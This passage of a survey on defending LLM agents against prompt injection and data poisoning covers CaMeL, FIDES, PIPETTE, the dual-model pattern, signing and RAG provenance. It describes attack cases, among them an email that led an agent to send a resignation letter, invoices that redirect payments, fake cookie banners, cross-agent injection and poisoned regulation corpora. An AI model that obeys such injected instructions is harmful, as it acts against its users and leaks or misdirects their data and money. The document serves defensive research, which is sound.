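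One attack it found was an email with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The company published no before-and-after success rates with the announcement. It expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully "solved".

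Retraining a model works only as well as the attacks it is trained on. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and *PISmith* (2026), on 560 practice tasks. Against the small open model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and yielded 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and yielded 4,282.

The researchers retrained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on each collection, either by rewarding successful runs or by having the model imitate correct ones. They then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 new tasks. The table gives the success rate of the strongest attack, with the number of tasks, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when not under attack.

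| Model and training | Strongest attack, trained on RL-Hammer | Strongest attack, trained on PISmith | Ordinary tasks, before training | Ordinary tasks, RL-Hammer / PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rewards | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) | 61.9% | 54.6% / 60.8% |
| Qwen, imitation | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) | 61.9% | 49.5% / 53.6% |
| Llama, rewards | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) | 40.2% | 29.9% / 25.8% |
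| Llama, imitation | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) | 40.2% | 15.5% / 16.5% |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only the first gap is large. The other gaps are one or two tasks, which chance could easily produce. Help Net Security points out that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the attack success rates are higher than they would be for typical tasks.

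He and colleagues think the attackers kept rewording a few techniques, so thousands of examples taught the agent to resist only those few. Their own system, PIPETTE, has a language model describe how each successful attack redirects the agent. It then breaks the descriptions down into a small set of recurring techniques and gives the attacker an extra reward:

extra reward = success × (1 − e)

Here success is 1 or 0, and e is a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the known techniques explain the new attack. A reworded old attack has an e close to 1 and earns almost nothing extra.

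PIPETTE also trains the agent to reason about whether an action serves the user's request, and gives feedback on individual tokens. With only a single reward for a whole run, an agent that ignores the injection but gives up on the task gets zero, the same as one that obeys the attacker. After PIPETTE training, attackers allowed about 250 tries succeeded on 0% to 10% of the 40 hard tasks, depending on the model. Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before.

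These attackers used a model with only 4 billion parameters, so a stronger model might do better. The researchers have not checked their technique scores against human judgement. They also do not claim that repetition fully explains why PISmith's larger collection worked less well.

### Data that is supposed to instruct

Suppose the clerk asks the office assistant to set up a new printer by following the steps in its manual. The manual is outside text, and the assistant has to follow its instructions. An attacker has added a step that sends the company's address book to a "support" address.

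A model that never obeyed commands in data would get a perfect separation score but wouldn't set up the printer. The hierarchy's rule would allow a step in the manual that sends out the address book, because the clerk said to follow the steps and this one conflicts with nothing. Yu and colleagues propose showing a tool's output to a model by itself and treating the output as suspect if the model responds with a tool call. Combined with a step that extracts only the data the agent expects, this check kept average attack success below 1% on AgentDojo. But it would flag every useful step in a printer manual, and the software would reject the manual or delete its instructions.

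In such cases, the model has to separate data from instructions by authority rather than grammar. The clerk has authorised the assistant to set up a printer using the method in the manual. The assistant can therefore follow steps in the manual that serve this purpose, but not steps that serve a new one, such as sharing the address book. A test could put a necessary step and an unrelated one in the same manual, and give credit only if the agent carries out the first and skips the second. PIPETTE's training on whether an action serves the user's request is close to this idea.

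The test works only if the request has a clear purpose. If the clerk says to handle whatever a supplier asks for, almost any action could qualify, and OpenAI advises users to avoid such broad instructions. The test can also miss a harmful step that serves the stated purpose. If the attacker changes only the download address for the printer's software, the step still belongs in the manual, and the printer may work. To reject the step, the assistant would have to know which addresses belong to the manufacturer.

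## Limiting what untrusted data can do

Training and classifiers make an agent less likely to follow a hostile email, but adaptive attackers have beaten most of these defenses that researchers have tested. A designer can instead assume that the model will sometimes follow the email, and restrict what the agent can do when that happens. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Ordinary software enforces this restriction, so it works even when the model doesn't recognize the attack.

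### One model plans and another reads

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant's work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model processes that text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes values between them.

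If a clerk asks for a summary of the latest email, the assistant works like this:

1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email.
2. The controller stores the text under a name, such as VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
4. The controller gives the real text to the quarantined model and stores its summary as VAR2.
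5. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the clerk.

An instruction in the email to delete files reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot delete anything. The protection fails if the quarantined model's output enters the privileged model's context, because that output may repeat the injection. Willison allows one exception, for output that software can check against a fixed list of categories.

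The pattern protects the choice of actions but not the values those actions use, as *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) points out. In the paper's example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different one. The privileged model, which never sees the address, then sends the document to the attacker.

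### CaMeL and the invoice

The same paper introduced CaMeL, which keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. Before any tool runs, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program, labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it, and tracks which values derive from which others. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call based on its content and the labels on its arguments.

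Suppose the clerk asks the office assistant to pay the latest invoice from a supplier called Norvik. The privileged model might write this plan:

```
email   = latest_email(sender = "Norvik")
amount  = ask_quarantined_model("amount due", email)
account = ask_quarantined_model("account number", email)
pay(account, amount)
```

An attacker has taken over Norvik's mailbox and added a line to the invoice that demands a second payment. Only the quarantined model reads that line. The plan contains one call to the payment tool, and nothing in the email can add another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information.

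How much the plan protects against an attack depends on how narrowly it limits the agent's actions. If the clerk had asked the assistant to pay whatever is due, the program would need a loop that makes one payment for each invoice in the inbox. The attacker could then get an extra payment by sending an extra invoice, and the agent would still be following its plan.

The email can also supply a false account number. If the payment tool has no policy, the interpreter passes that number to the tool and the money goes to the attacker. But the label on `account` records that it came from an email, so a policy can catch it:

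```
before pay(account, amount):
    allow if account came only from the supplier register
    otherwise ask the clerk
```

Genuine invoices can pass without a question only if the plan looks up the account in the register instead of reading it from the email. The clerk typed the supplier's name, so the email doesn't influence the lookup.

The amount is harder to protect, because the assistant normally learns it from the invoice. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a rule that forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount derives from untrusted data. Here, the rule would block payment of an inflated amount, but it would also block payment of every genuine invoice. A company could instead accept an amount from the email if it does not exceed the amount on the matching purchase order. The table shows the result of each policy. In all but the first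 row, the plan takes the account number from the register.

| Policy on the payment tool | Demand for a second payment | False account number | Inflated amount | Genuine invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Paid |
| Account must come from the register | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Paid |
| Account and amount must both be trusted | Fails | Fails | Fails | Not paid |
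| Account from the register, amount within the purchase order | Fails | Fails | Fails | Paid |

CaMeL checks each policy only when the plan reaches the tool call, so a long task can fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before it runs. It turns the plan into a diagram of possible steps, follows the labels along every path and searches for a path that violates a policy. It describes any such path to the privileged model, which can write a new plan. Because CaMeLoT treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

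### Choices that leave no label

A policy that looks only at arguments can miss the email's influence on whether a call happens at all. Suppose the plan contained these lines:

```
if ask_quarantined_model("is this urgent, yes or no", email) == "yes":
    pay(account_from_register, amount_from_order)
```

Both arguments come from the company's own records, so the payment satisfies the policy. But the sender triggered the payment by calling the invoice urgent. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, finds that labels that follow data but not the branches that depend on it are insufficient for some plans. CaMeL's strict mode also labels whatever depends on a branch, but the analysis does not model that mode.

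### FIDES and information-flow labels

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, gives each piece of data two labels. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. When the system combines data, the result gets the more restrictive label of each kind. Anything derived from a trusted and an untrusted source is untrusted, and anything derived from two documents is open only to people who may read both:

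{Ann, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dev} = {Ben, Cara}

FIDES can then enforce two basic policies. A tool call with serious consequences may go ahead only if untrusted data did not influence it, and information may go only to people its label permits to read it. Developers can relax the first policy, which protects integrity, for particular arguments of a tool call. For instance, they can require a trusted recipient for a message but allow its text to come from a web search.

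In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the whole program at the start, while the planning model in FIDES chooses one action at a time and can receive some of the results. FIDES hides a value behind a variable name only if showing it would make the context less trusted. For an email, the planner might receive a reliable timestamp but only a variable name in place of the body. To use information from the body, it can have an isolated model answer yes or no, or choose from a short list. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little for an instruction, so a policy can let the planner act on it.

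Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the stored data that are identical in everything public and may differ in what is secret. Let g be the combined effect of the tool calls the agent makes in some run. Explicit secrecy requires that

if d₁ and d₂ have the same public part, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) also have the same public part

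The same calls therefore produce the same public result whatever the secrets are. However, the property does not prevent an outsider from inferring secrets from which calls the agent makes. If the assistant books a courier only when a confidential file shows that a contract is signed, the courier company can infer the signature from the booking. A stronger property, non-interference, would prevent this, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had used a tool that might read a secret.

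### Security, usefulness and cost

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the benchmark that scores the user's and the attacker's tasks separately. They report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. With CaMeL, the median task needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that CaMeL was much more secure on this benchmark than defenses that mark the data or repeat the user's request.

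Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The basic agent in the table reads all tool results directly. The last four columns show the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
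| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policies stopped the attacks in both agents, but FIDES completed more tasks under them. The 8% improvement over a basic agent reported in the paper's summary is relative to a basic agent with the same policies. On average across the four environments, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, while the basic agent completed 42% with the policies and 84% without them. With GPT-4o, protection therefore lowered task completion from 84% to 50%. A stronger model reduces this loss, since OpenAI's o1 completed 68% of the travel tasks with FIDES, compared with 41% for GPT-4o.

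The FIDES and CaMeL results are not directly comparable because Costa and colleagues used different models and labelled a data field as untrusted everywhere if any AgentDojo attack used it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) compares the token use of adapted versions of both systems on computer-use tasks. The adapted CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. The adapted FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it resent the full history to the planner at every step.

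### Browsers, changing plans and several agents

AgentDojo's tools have fixed names and predictable results, but an agent that operates a computer through its screen cannot predict whether a page will show a login form or a cookie banner. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write branches for the screens the agent might encounter, and a quarantined vision model identified which one had appeared. These plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 calls and 3.7 branches on AgentDojo.

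According to the paper's abstract, this design keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure is based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do undefended, with a task counted as completed if any of five attempts worked. The protected agent completed 28.4% of them on the first attempt. Allowing five attempts is generous for an agent that sends emails or edits files, since a failed attempt may leave something to repair.

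These experiments used no data policies, partly because the same click may close a banner or buy a product, depending on what is under the pointer. An attacker can exploit this by influencing which of the planned branches the agent takes. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner. Plans for browsing usually include a step that dismisses such banners, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Comparing the picture with the page's code stopped this attack for simple advertisements but not for ones built as small web pages.

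AGENTSYS, from Wen and colleagues, lets the plan change as the agent learns more. The main agent passes each tool call to a worker with its own context window. The worker reads the raw result and returns only values in a predefined format, so the main agent's context never contains the email or web page itself. The software then discards the worker's context, which also prevents an injection from influencing every later step. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 0.78% of the time, and the agent completed 64.36% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.54% without the defence. Isolation alone gave an attack success rate of 2.19%, and additional checks on the workers' actions reduced it further. This is a better trade-off between security and task completion than FIDES achieved, but it lacks a comparable guarantee because a returned text field can still contain the attacker's words.

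Giving CaMeL to every agent in a group does not protect the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asked one agent to look up job applicants and another to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. An applicant's record contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator never read the record, but its program pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the email to its plan.

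The proposed remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels added. Adding the channels reduced the number of completed tasks, though less so for the strongest models. The 0.2% rate suggests that few of the benchmark's attacks tried to cross between agents, so it is a poor guide to how often an attacker who knew about this weakness would succeed.

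### Simpler designs

A developer with a narrow task may not need labels or a special interpreter. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, including the two-model pattern and its extension to programs like CaMeL's.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, but the user's own message may be hostile |
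| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading outside data | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a simple value | Make the value for its own document wrong |
| Two models | The planner handles outside text only by name | Change the values behind the names |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Change the values the program uses |
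| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion |

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" illustrates map-reduce with an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can still be misclassified as an invoice and sent to the accounts department, but its author could have achieved that by writing an ordinary invoice.

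Meta's Rule of Two, published in October 2025, is a quicker check. It says that within one session, an agent should do at most two of three things, which are processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing something or communicating externally. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check should supervise the agent. The rule resembles the lethal trifecta, but it also covers changes such as payments and deletions. The office assistant has all three properties, so it needs supervision. An agent with only two can still do damage. One that reads web comments and edits a public page has no private data to leak, but a commenter might get it to publish a lie.

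Least privilege, an old principle of computer security, means giving a program only the permissions its work requires. The office assistant's payment tool could pay only registered suppliers and enforce a daily limit, regardless of what the model does. In some agents, the model chooses the tools it needs for each request before it reads any data, and the software then turns off the others. In Costa and colleagues' test, this reduced successful injections from 152 to 20. It cannot prevent misuse of a tool that the task requires, such as the payment tool when the clerk wants to pay an invoice.

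### Confirmation prompts and Safe Url

Many systems ask the user before a risky action. Willison expected this to work badly, because people who have to approve everything learn to click "OK" as fast as they can. If one request in 10,000 is hostile, a clerk who gets 100 requests a day will approve genuine ones for about 100 days before the first attack. The approval request also has to include information the clerk can check it against, such as the account number on record, because a false account number looks like any other.

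OpenAI's Safe Url mechanism looks for cases in which the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, for example inside a web address. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way to do the task. OpenAI says such cases are rare, so users should see few confirmation prompts and be more likely to read them.

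Safe Url controls one kind of sink, the transfer of data to outsiders. It would not stop the office assistant from paying the wrong account or giving the clerk a false answer. It also has to detect the information as it leaves, and OpenAI's announcement does not say how often it misses it.

### Tasks that the data defines

Isolation works best when the user's request already determines the steps. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether a single sequence of tool calls would work whatever the data contained. The sequence depended on the data in only 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but in about 43% of Slack tasks and 44% of banking tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks the resulting payments, as its policies require, so the user's task fails.

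Restricted answers help if the developer can list the possibilities in advance. For example, an assistant can check whether an email asks for a meeting, then extract the date and create the event. But the developer can't list the steps in a printer manual that nobody has read yet. The planner would have to read the manual to plan those steps, and the manual could then influence it. The user would have to approve the steps or treat the manual as trusted, which again requires judging its source.

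### The work of writing policies

CaMeL's guarantees about values depend on policies that someone has to write and maintain. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed the system as the first convincing defence that did not rely on more AI, but the need for these policies made him nervous. He still struggles with Amazon's cloud permission settings after two decades of working on application security. The invoice table shows how easily a reasonable-looking rule can leave a gap or block all the work.

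The labels also have to be assigned carefully. Costa and colleagues suggest inferring who may read an email from its sender and recipients, but acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely. A company would have to decide whether to trust its supplier register, based on who can edit it.

In *PlanGuard*, Gong and Deng (2026) try to avoid handwritten policies. An isolated model receives only the user's request and lists the tool calls that the request should require. Software then compares each call the agent makes with the list. They tested this on 1,054 attacks, using an agent they had told to obey any command in a tool's output. Attack success fell from 72.8% to zero, but strict matching also blocked 27% of harmless cases in one half of the test and 38% in the other. This often happened because the agent had written an expected argument in a slightly different form.

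To fix this, a second model judges calls that use an expected tool with unexpected arguments. Wrongful blocks fell to about 1% and 3%, and no attacks succeeded. The protection is deterministic only for tools missing from the list, although Gong and Deng describe the whole result that way. For arguments, it again depends on a model's judgement, and this model reads the agent's stated reasoning, which a hostile email may have shaped.

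### Harm through text

None of these designs prevents the quarantined model from writing something false. Its summary of an email can leave out a warning or call a fraudulent attachment urgent, and the controller will show that summary to the user. Willison also described an attack in which the displayed text persuades the user to copy encoded private data into an attacker's website. This attack can leak data even when the software blocks every link and the agent calls no forbidden tool.

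Benchmarks often leave such cases out. Gong and Deng study only unauthorised tool use. Costa and colleagues report zero successful attacks against FIDES with policies, but they exclude three cases that AgentDojo scored as successful. They removed these as scoring errors, actions that the policies allowed or attacks that changed only text.

False text can also defeat a policy later. Suppose the assistant's summary says that Norvik has changed banks, and the clerk updates the supplier register. The next payment uses the account number in the register, as the policy requires, and goes to the attacker.

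### What products use

Released products mostly restrict particular actions rather than separate the planner from everything it reads. OpenAI uses Safe Url in ChatGPT, for navigation and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and for searches and navigation in Deep Research. Small applications that ChatGPT creates or uses run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communication and prompts the user for consent. Microsoft 365 Copilot removes certain links and images from outside content, as the fixes for EchoLeak showed.

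Google's browser agent comes closer to the two-model pattern, which Google names among its inspirations, along with CaMeL. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025) describes a second model that can veto each action the agent proposes. This model receives information about the action but not the raw web page. But the main planner still reads web pages, so a hostile page can influence what it proposes. Chrome also prompts the user before steps such as a purchase.

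Google and Microsoft have released the code for CaMeL and FIDES, and other researchers have built on both. The results above for both systems all come from benchmarks, where the tools and tasks are known in advance and someone has already written the policies.

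## Recording and verifying where data came from

CaMeL's policies can restrict payments to accounts in the supplier register, but they don't check whether the register is accurate. To prevent or trace a false entry, the company needs a record of where each entry came from. Developers face the same problem with pages in a training set and documents in a reference corpus.

### Origin, integrity and truth

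A good provenance record for an invoice would include the sender, the time of arrival, a fingerprint of the file, and an entry for each later change naming the person who made it. The clerk could use it to check who issued the invoice and whether anyone has changed it. But it wouldn't show whether the account number is correct, because suppliers make mistakes and a thief can send an invoice from a supplier's mailbox.

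Cryptography has the same limit. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes three kinds of claim that a developer can sign about a model: its fingerprint, the process and inputs that produced it, or a property such as a test score. All three include the words "as attested by identity A". The signature proves that A made the claim, but not that A measured the score honestly. CoSAI's remedy is for users to trust A less if a claim turns out to be false.

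### Hash manifests

A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a short string. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 string. The maintainer of a dataset can publish a manifest that lists the address of each item xᵢ with its hash:

hᵢ = H(xᵢ)

Anyone who later downloads the item computes the hash of what they receive and discards the item if the hash differs from hᵢ. This stops the expired-domain attack, because the new owner's picture has a different hash. It doesn't help if the attacker poisoned the page before the maintainer hashed it. The poisoned version then passes the check, and a corrected version would fail.

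Harmless changes to an image also alter its hash. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, Carlini and colleagues found 2.9 million still online, of which only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard about 62% of the available images. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker could design a poisoned image to pass it.

Hashes are less useful for text crawled from the web. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other agencies from the US, UK, Australia and New Zealand, notes that a crawled page has no trusted original to compare it with. A developer can record the page's address, the date of the crawl and a hash of the crawler's copy. The hash would reveal later tampering with the stored copy, but none of these records would show who wrote a comment on the page. Dolma 3 consists almost entirely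 of crawled pages, so probably little of its text has a verified author.

For crawled data, the guidance suggests keeping an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites, but could still do this by publishing copies, as in attacks on voting. For Wikipedia, the guidance suggests copying articles in random order, or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them. With either measure, a malicious edit must survive longer, although reviewers may miss a subtle one.

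### Signed models and datasets

An attacker who can replace a file may also be able to replace the manifest that contains its hash. A digital signature makes this detectable. The publisher computes the signature from the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the manifest is unchanged.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign AI models, developed at the Open Source Security Foundation. One signature covers a manifest, which lists the hashes of all the files that belong together, such as the weights, configuration and datasets. The user's software checks the signature, hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the manifest. CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could change it between training and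 publication. It also recommends checking the model again just before loading it.

This check would detect the change if an attacker broke into a company's storage and edited a few of a model's neurons, unless the attacker also had the signing key. It would not detect a backdoor from poisoned pretraining data, because the publisher would have signed the model with the backdoor already in it.

The user also has to decide whose signatures to accept. OMS supports company certificates, Sigstore (a service that ties signatures to online identities), and self-signed certificates, which anyone can create. An attacker can produce a valid signature for a malicious model with their own key, so the user's software must check the signer against a list of trusted identities.

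Signing has developed more slowly for datasets than for models. In April 2025, Google described dataset signing as a future goal. The OMS format published that June can include dataset files, but Maruseac and colleagues were still planning to add information about the sources of training data. A signature on a dataset can therefore identify who released it without showing where its contents came from.

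### Media files and email

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching signed histories, called Content Credentials, to images and other media. A camera or editing program can record how it made or changed the file and sign that record together with a hash of the content. Someone who doctors a signed news photograph can't present the result as the agency's signed original, but they can remove the record and post the picture without it. Many genuine pictures also have no record. A photographer can also sign an unaltered picture of a staged scene. The guidance from NSA and its partners warns that this metadata alone does not show whether content is true.

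Email has three related standards for checking the sending domain. SPF lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send its mail. DKIM has the sending server sign each message, and receivers can check the signature against a key in the domain's public records. DMARC lets the owner ask receivers to reject a message if neither check passes for the domain in its "From" line. If the supplier Norvik uses all three, forging an invoice from its domain is hard. But an attacker can still pass every check by taking over a Norvik mailbox, or by registering a similar-looking domain and configuring it correctly. The EchoLeak attack did not need a forged sender, because Copilot would read email from any outsider.

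### How processing loses the record

Even a complete record is useful only if it stays attached to the text. Software can lose the record at several points between the original document and the model's context window.

| Step | What can disappear | What the software could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Email headers, media credentials, the boundary between an article and its comments | The author and source of each block of text |
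| Splitting into passages | The link to the document, whose hash does not match a single passage | A document identifier and a hash for each passage |
| Summarising | The source of each statement | A list of all the sources |
| Rewriting for training | The original wording and its hash | The original's identifier and the name of the rewriting model |
| Copying between agents | The boundary between the user's request and outside text | Source labels, sent separately from the instructions |

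Rewriting makes planted claims especially hard to trace. Graf and colleagues found that most planted claims survive rewriting in new words, so a developer who later discovered that a page was malicious could not find the rewritten claim by searching for the original text.

The guidance recommends storing each changed version of the data as a new entry in a signed, append-only database. The developer could then follow the links from a malicious page to everything derived from it. Before each training run, the software should check the database's certificate and stop the run if the check fails. This record is less useful for summaries, because a summary of 40 documents would list all 40 as sources without showing which one supplied a false sentence.

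### A manifest for building regulations

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested a hash manifest on a system that answers questions about UK building rules. The system uses LightRAG, which retrieves passages along with short descriptions of things mentioned in the documents and how they are related. A language model writes these descriptions during indexing.

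One defence removed passages from documents not on the manifest. Another checked each answer against the passages it cited and could withhold an answer it could not confirm. The table covers 72 questions under attack and 78 others. An attack succeeded if the answer gave the attacker's value and omitted the correct one.

| Defence | Attack success | Refused under attack | Correct under attack | Correct on other questions |
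|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Manifest | 2.3% | 0% | 85.7% | 92.3% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Both | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

The combination reached zero attack success mainly by refusing to answer. The manifest alone was far more useful, although it did not check whether passages were true. The loss of accuracy may not always be so small, however, because another version of the filter reduced accuracy on unpoisoned documents by 32 points.

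The attacks that still succeeded apparently worked through the descriptions. LightRAG can combine material from several documents in one description without recording which document each part came from, so the filter could not remove the poisoned parts. In two cases that the thesis examined closely, the false claim always appeared in the descriptions and never in the retrieved passages.

A real amendment to the regulations reached the model through the descriptions too. When it was indexed but left off the manifest, the manifest filter blocked its passages, but the descriptions still included its wording for 14 of the 16 questions on which this could be measured. With the filter on, the system answered 17 of 20 questions about the amendment correctly in this case, compared with 16 when the amendment was indexed and on the manifest, and three when it was absent. In a system without such descriptions,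 the filter would probably have made the amendment unavailable. The thesis therefore recommends approving documents before indexing them and providing an authenticated way to add official amendments.

Knowing who issued an amendment also matters because forged ones are persuasive. The thesis tested planted notices of fictitious amendments, and all 18 answers contained the false value and the claim that it had replaced the old rule. CorruptRAG uses the same technique. An official signature could distinguish a real amendment from a forged one with equally convincing wording.

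Xu and colleagues list D-RAG and Proof-Carrying Answers among the few defences that protect the corpus itself. D-RAG decentralises provenance and access control, while Proof-Carrying Answers cryptographically links an answer to its evidence. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) combines checks when documents enter the corpus, when the system retrieves them and when the model answers, and it weights documents by provenance. It reduced attack success from 79% to 1% on 100 questions. That result is for all the checks together, against an attacker who did not adapt to them. The later checks work only if poisoned passages are a minority of those retrieved.

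### False statements with valid signatures

An employee authorised to sign documents can sign a false one. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) considers an insider who can edit a government tax assistant's documents. The insider changes a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500 and signs the new version. If the system checks only signatures, the attack succeeds as often as it would with no defence.

Filters that compare embeddings probably won't detect the change either. Patil tested 174 pairs of passages that differed only in a number, using two embedding models. At a detection threshold of 0.05, none of the changes were detected with either model. At 0.02, one was detected with one model and three with the other. Patil also gives a proof that such filters must fail, but it assumes that changing a number affects only the vectors for that number's tokens. In a transformer, the vectors for the surrounding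 tokens can change too, so the measurements are better evidence than the proof.

RAGShield instead extracts amounts and percentages and compares them with those in other documents in the corpus. It detected all 430 attacks that Patil generated from US tax documents. But Patil wrote the extraction patterns for this kind of text. The comparison also needs another document that gives the correct number, so an insider who changed every copy could defeat it.

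*Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) covers systems that continuously add new documents. Because an attacker could control a trusted source, its method does not promote a new document to full use based on provenance alone.

### Tracing an answer to its source

An investigator who has a false answer needs to know which document produced it, and the answer's citations may not show this. The EchoLeak email, for example, asked Copilot not to mention it. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) proposes a stricter test. If a model answers question Q with A after reading text T, a set of sentences P from T counts as verifiable provenance when

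M(Q, P) = A

where M(Q, P) is the model's answer from those sentences alone. The set is minimal if removing any sentence changes the answer. For the bank assistant that gave a fraudster's phone number, the set might be a single sentence from a forum reply. An employee could check that sentence without reading every retrieved page.

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, remove one retrieved document at a time and measure how much the answer and its citations change. In their worked example, one cited document had little influence, while seven uncited ones affected the output. But they set the threshold so that about half the documents count as influential, which makes the count of seven hard to interpret. They did not run this test on their full set of 7,405 questions, because it would have required about 11 model runs per question.

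### Official guidance and EU law

The US cybersecurity agency CISA published the joint guidance on 22 May 2025. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance, but does not require them to follow it. As well as recommending hashes and provenance records, the guidance says that whoever revises a dataset should sign the new version. It advises buyers to consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models are free of known compromised data. It also advises organisations that cannot vet web-crawled data to avoid it until better ways of establishing trust exist. For developers of large general models, the agencies call filtering a "best-effort endeavor" and say that they cannot yet prescribe precise methods.

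The EU AI Act regulates high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Article 10 requires developers who train such systems to have proper data management practices, which must cover how the data was collected and where it came from. Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour, with measures against data poisoning and poisoned pretrained components where appropriate. Neither article prescribes hashes or signatures. Article 10 covers training, validation and testing data, so it does not clearly apply to documents that a RAG system retrieves in use, although Article 15(5) could cover attacks through those documents.

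These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed them to December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

### Small publishers and anonymous writers

The joint guidance advises organisations to use only authoritative sources where possible. If many developers did this, large publishers would benefit, because they have recognised names and staff to manage signing keys. Personal blogs and volunteer projects could disappear from training data and search answers. A rule requiring real names would also endanger whistleblowers and people writing under repressive governments.

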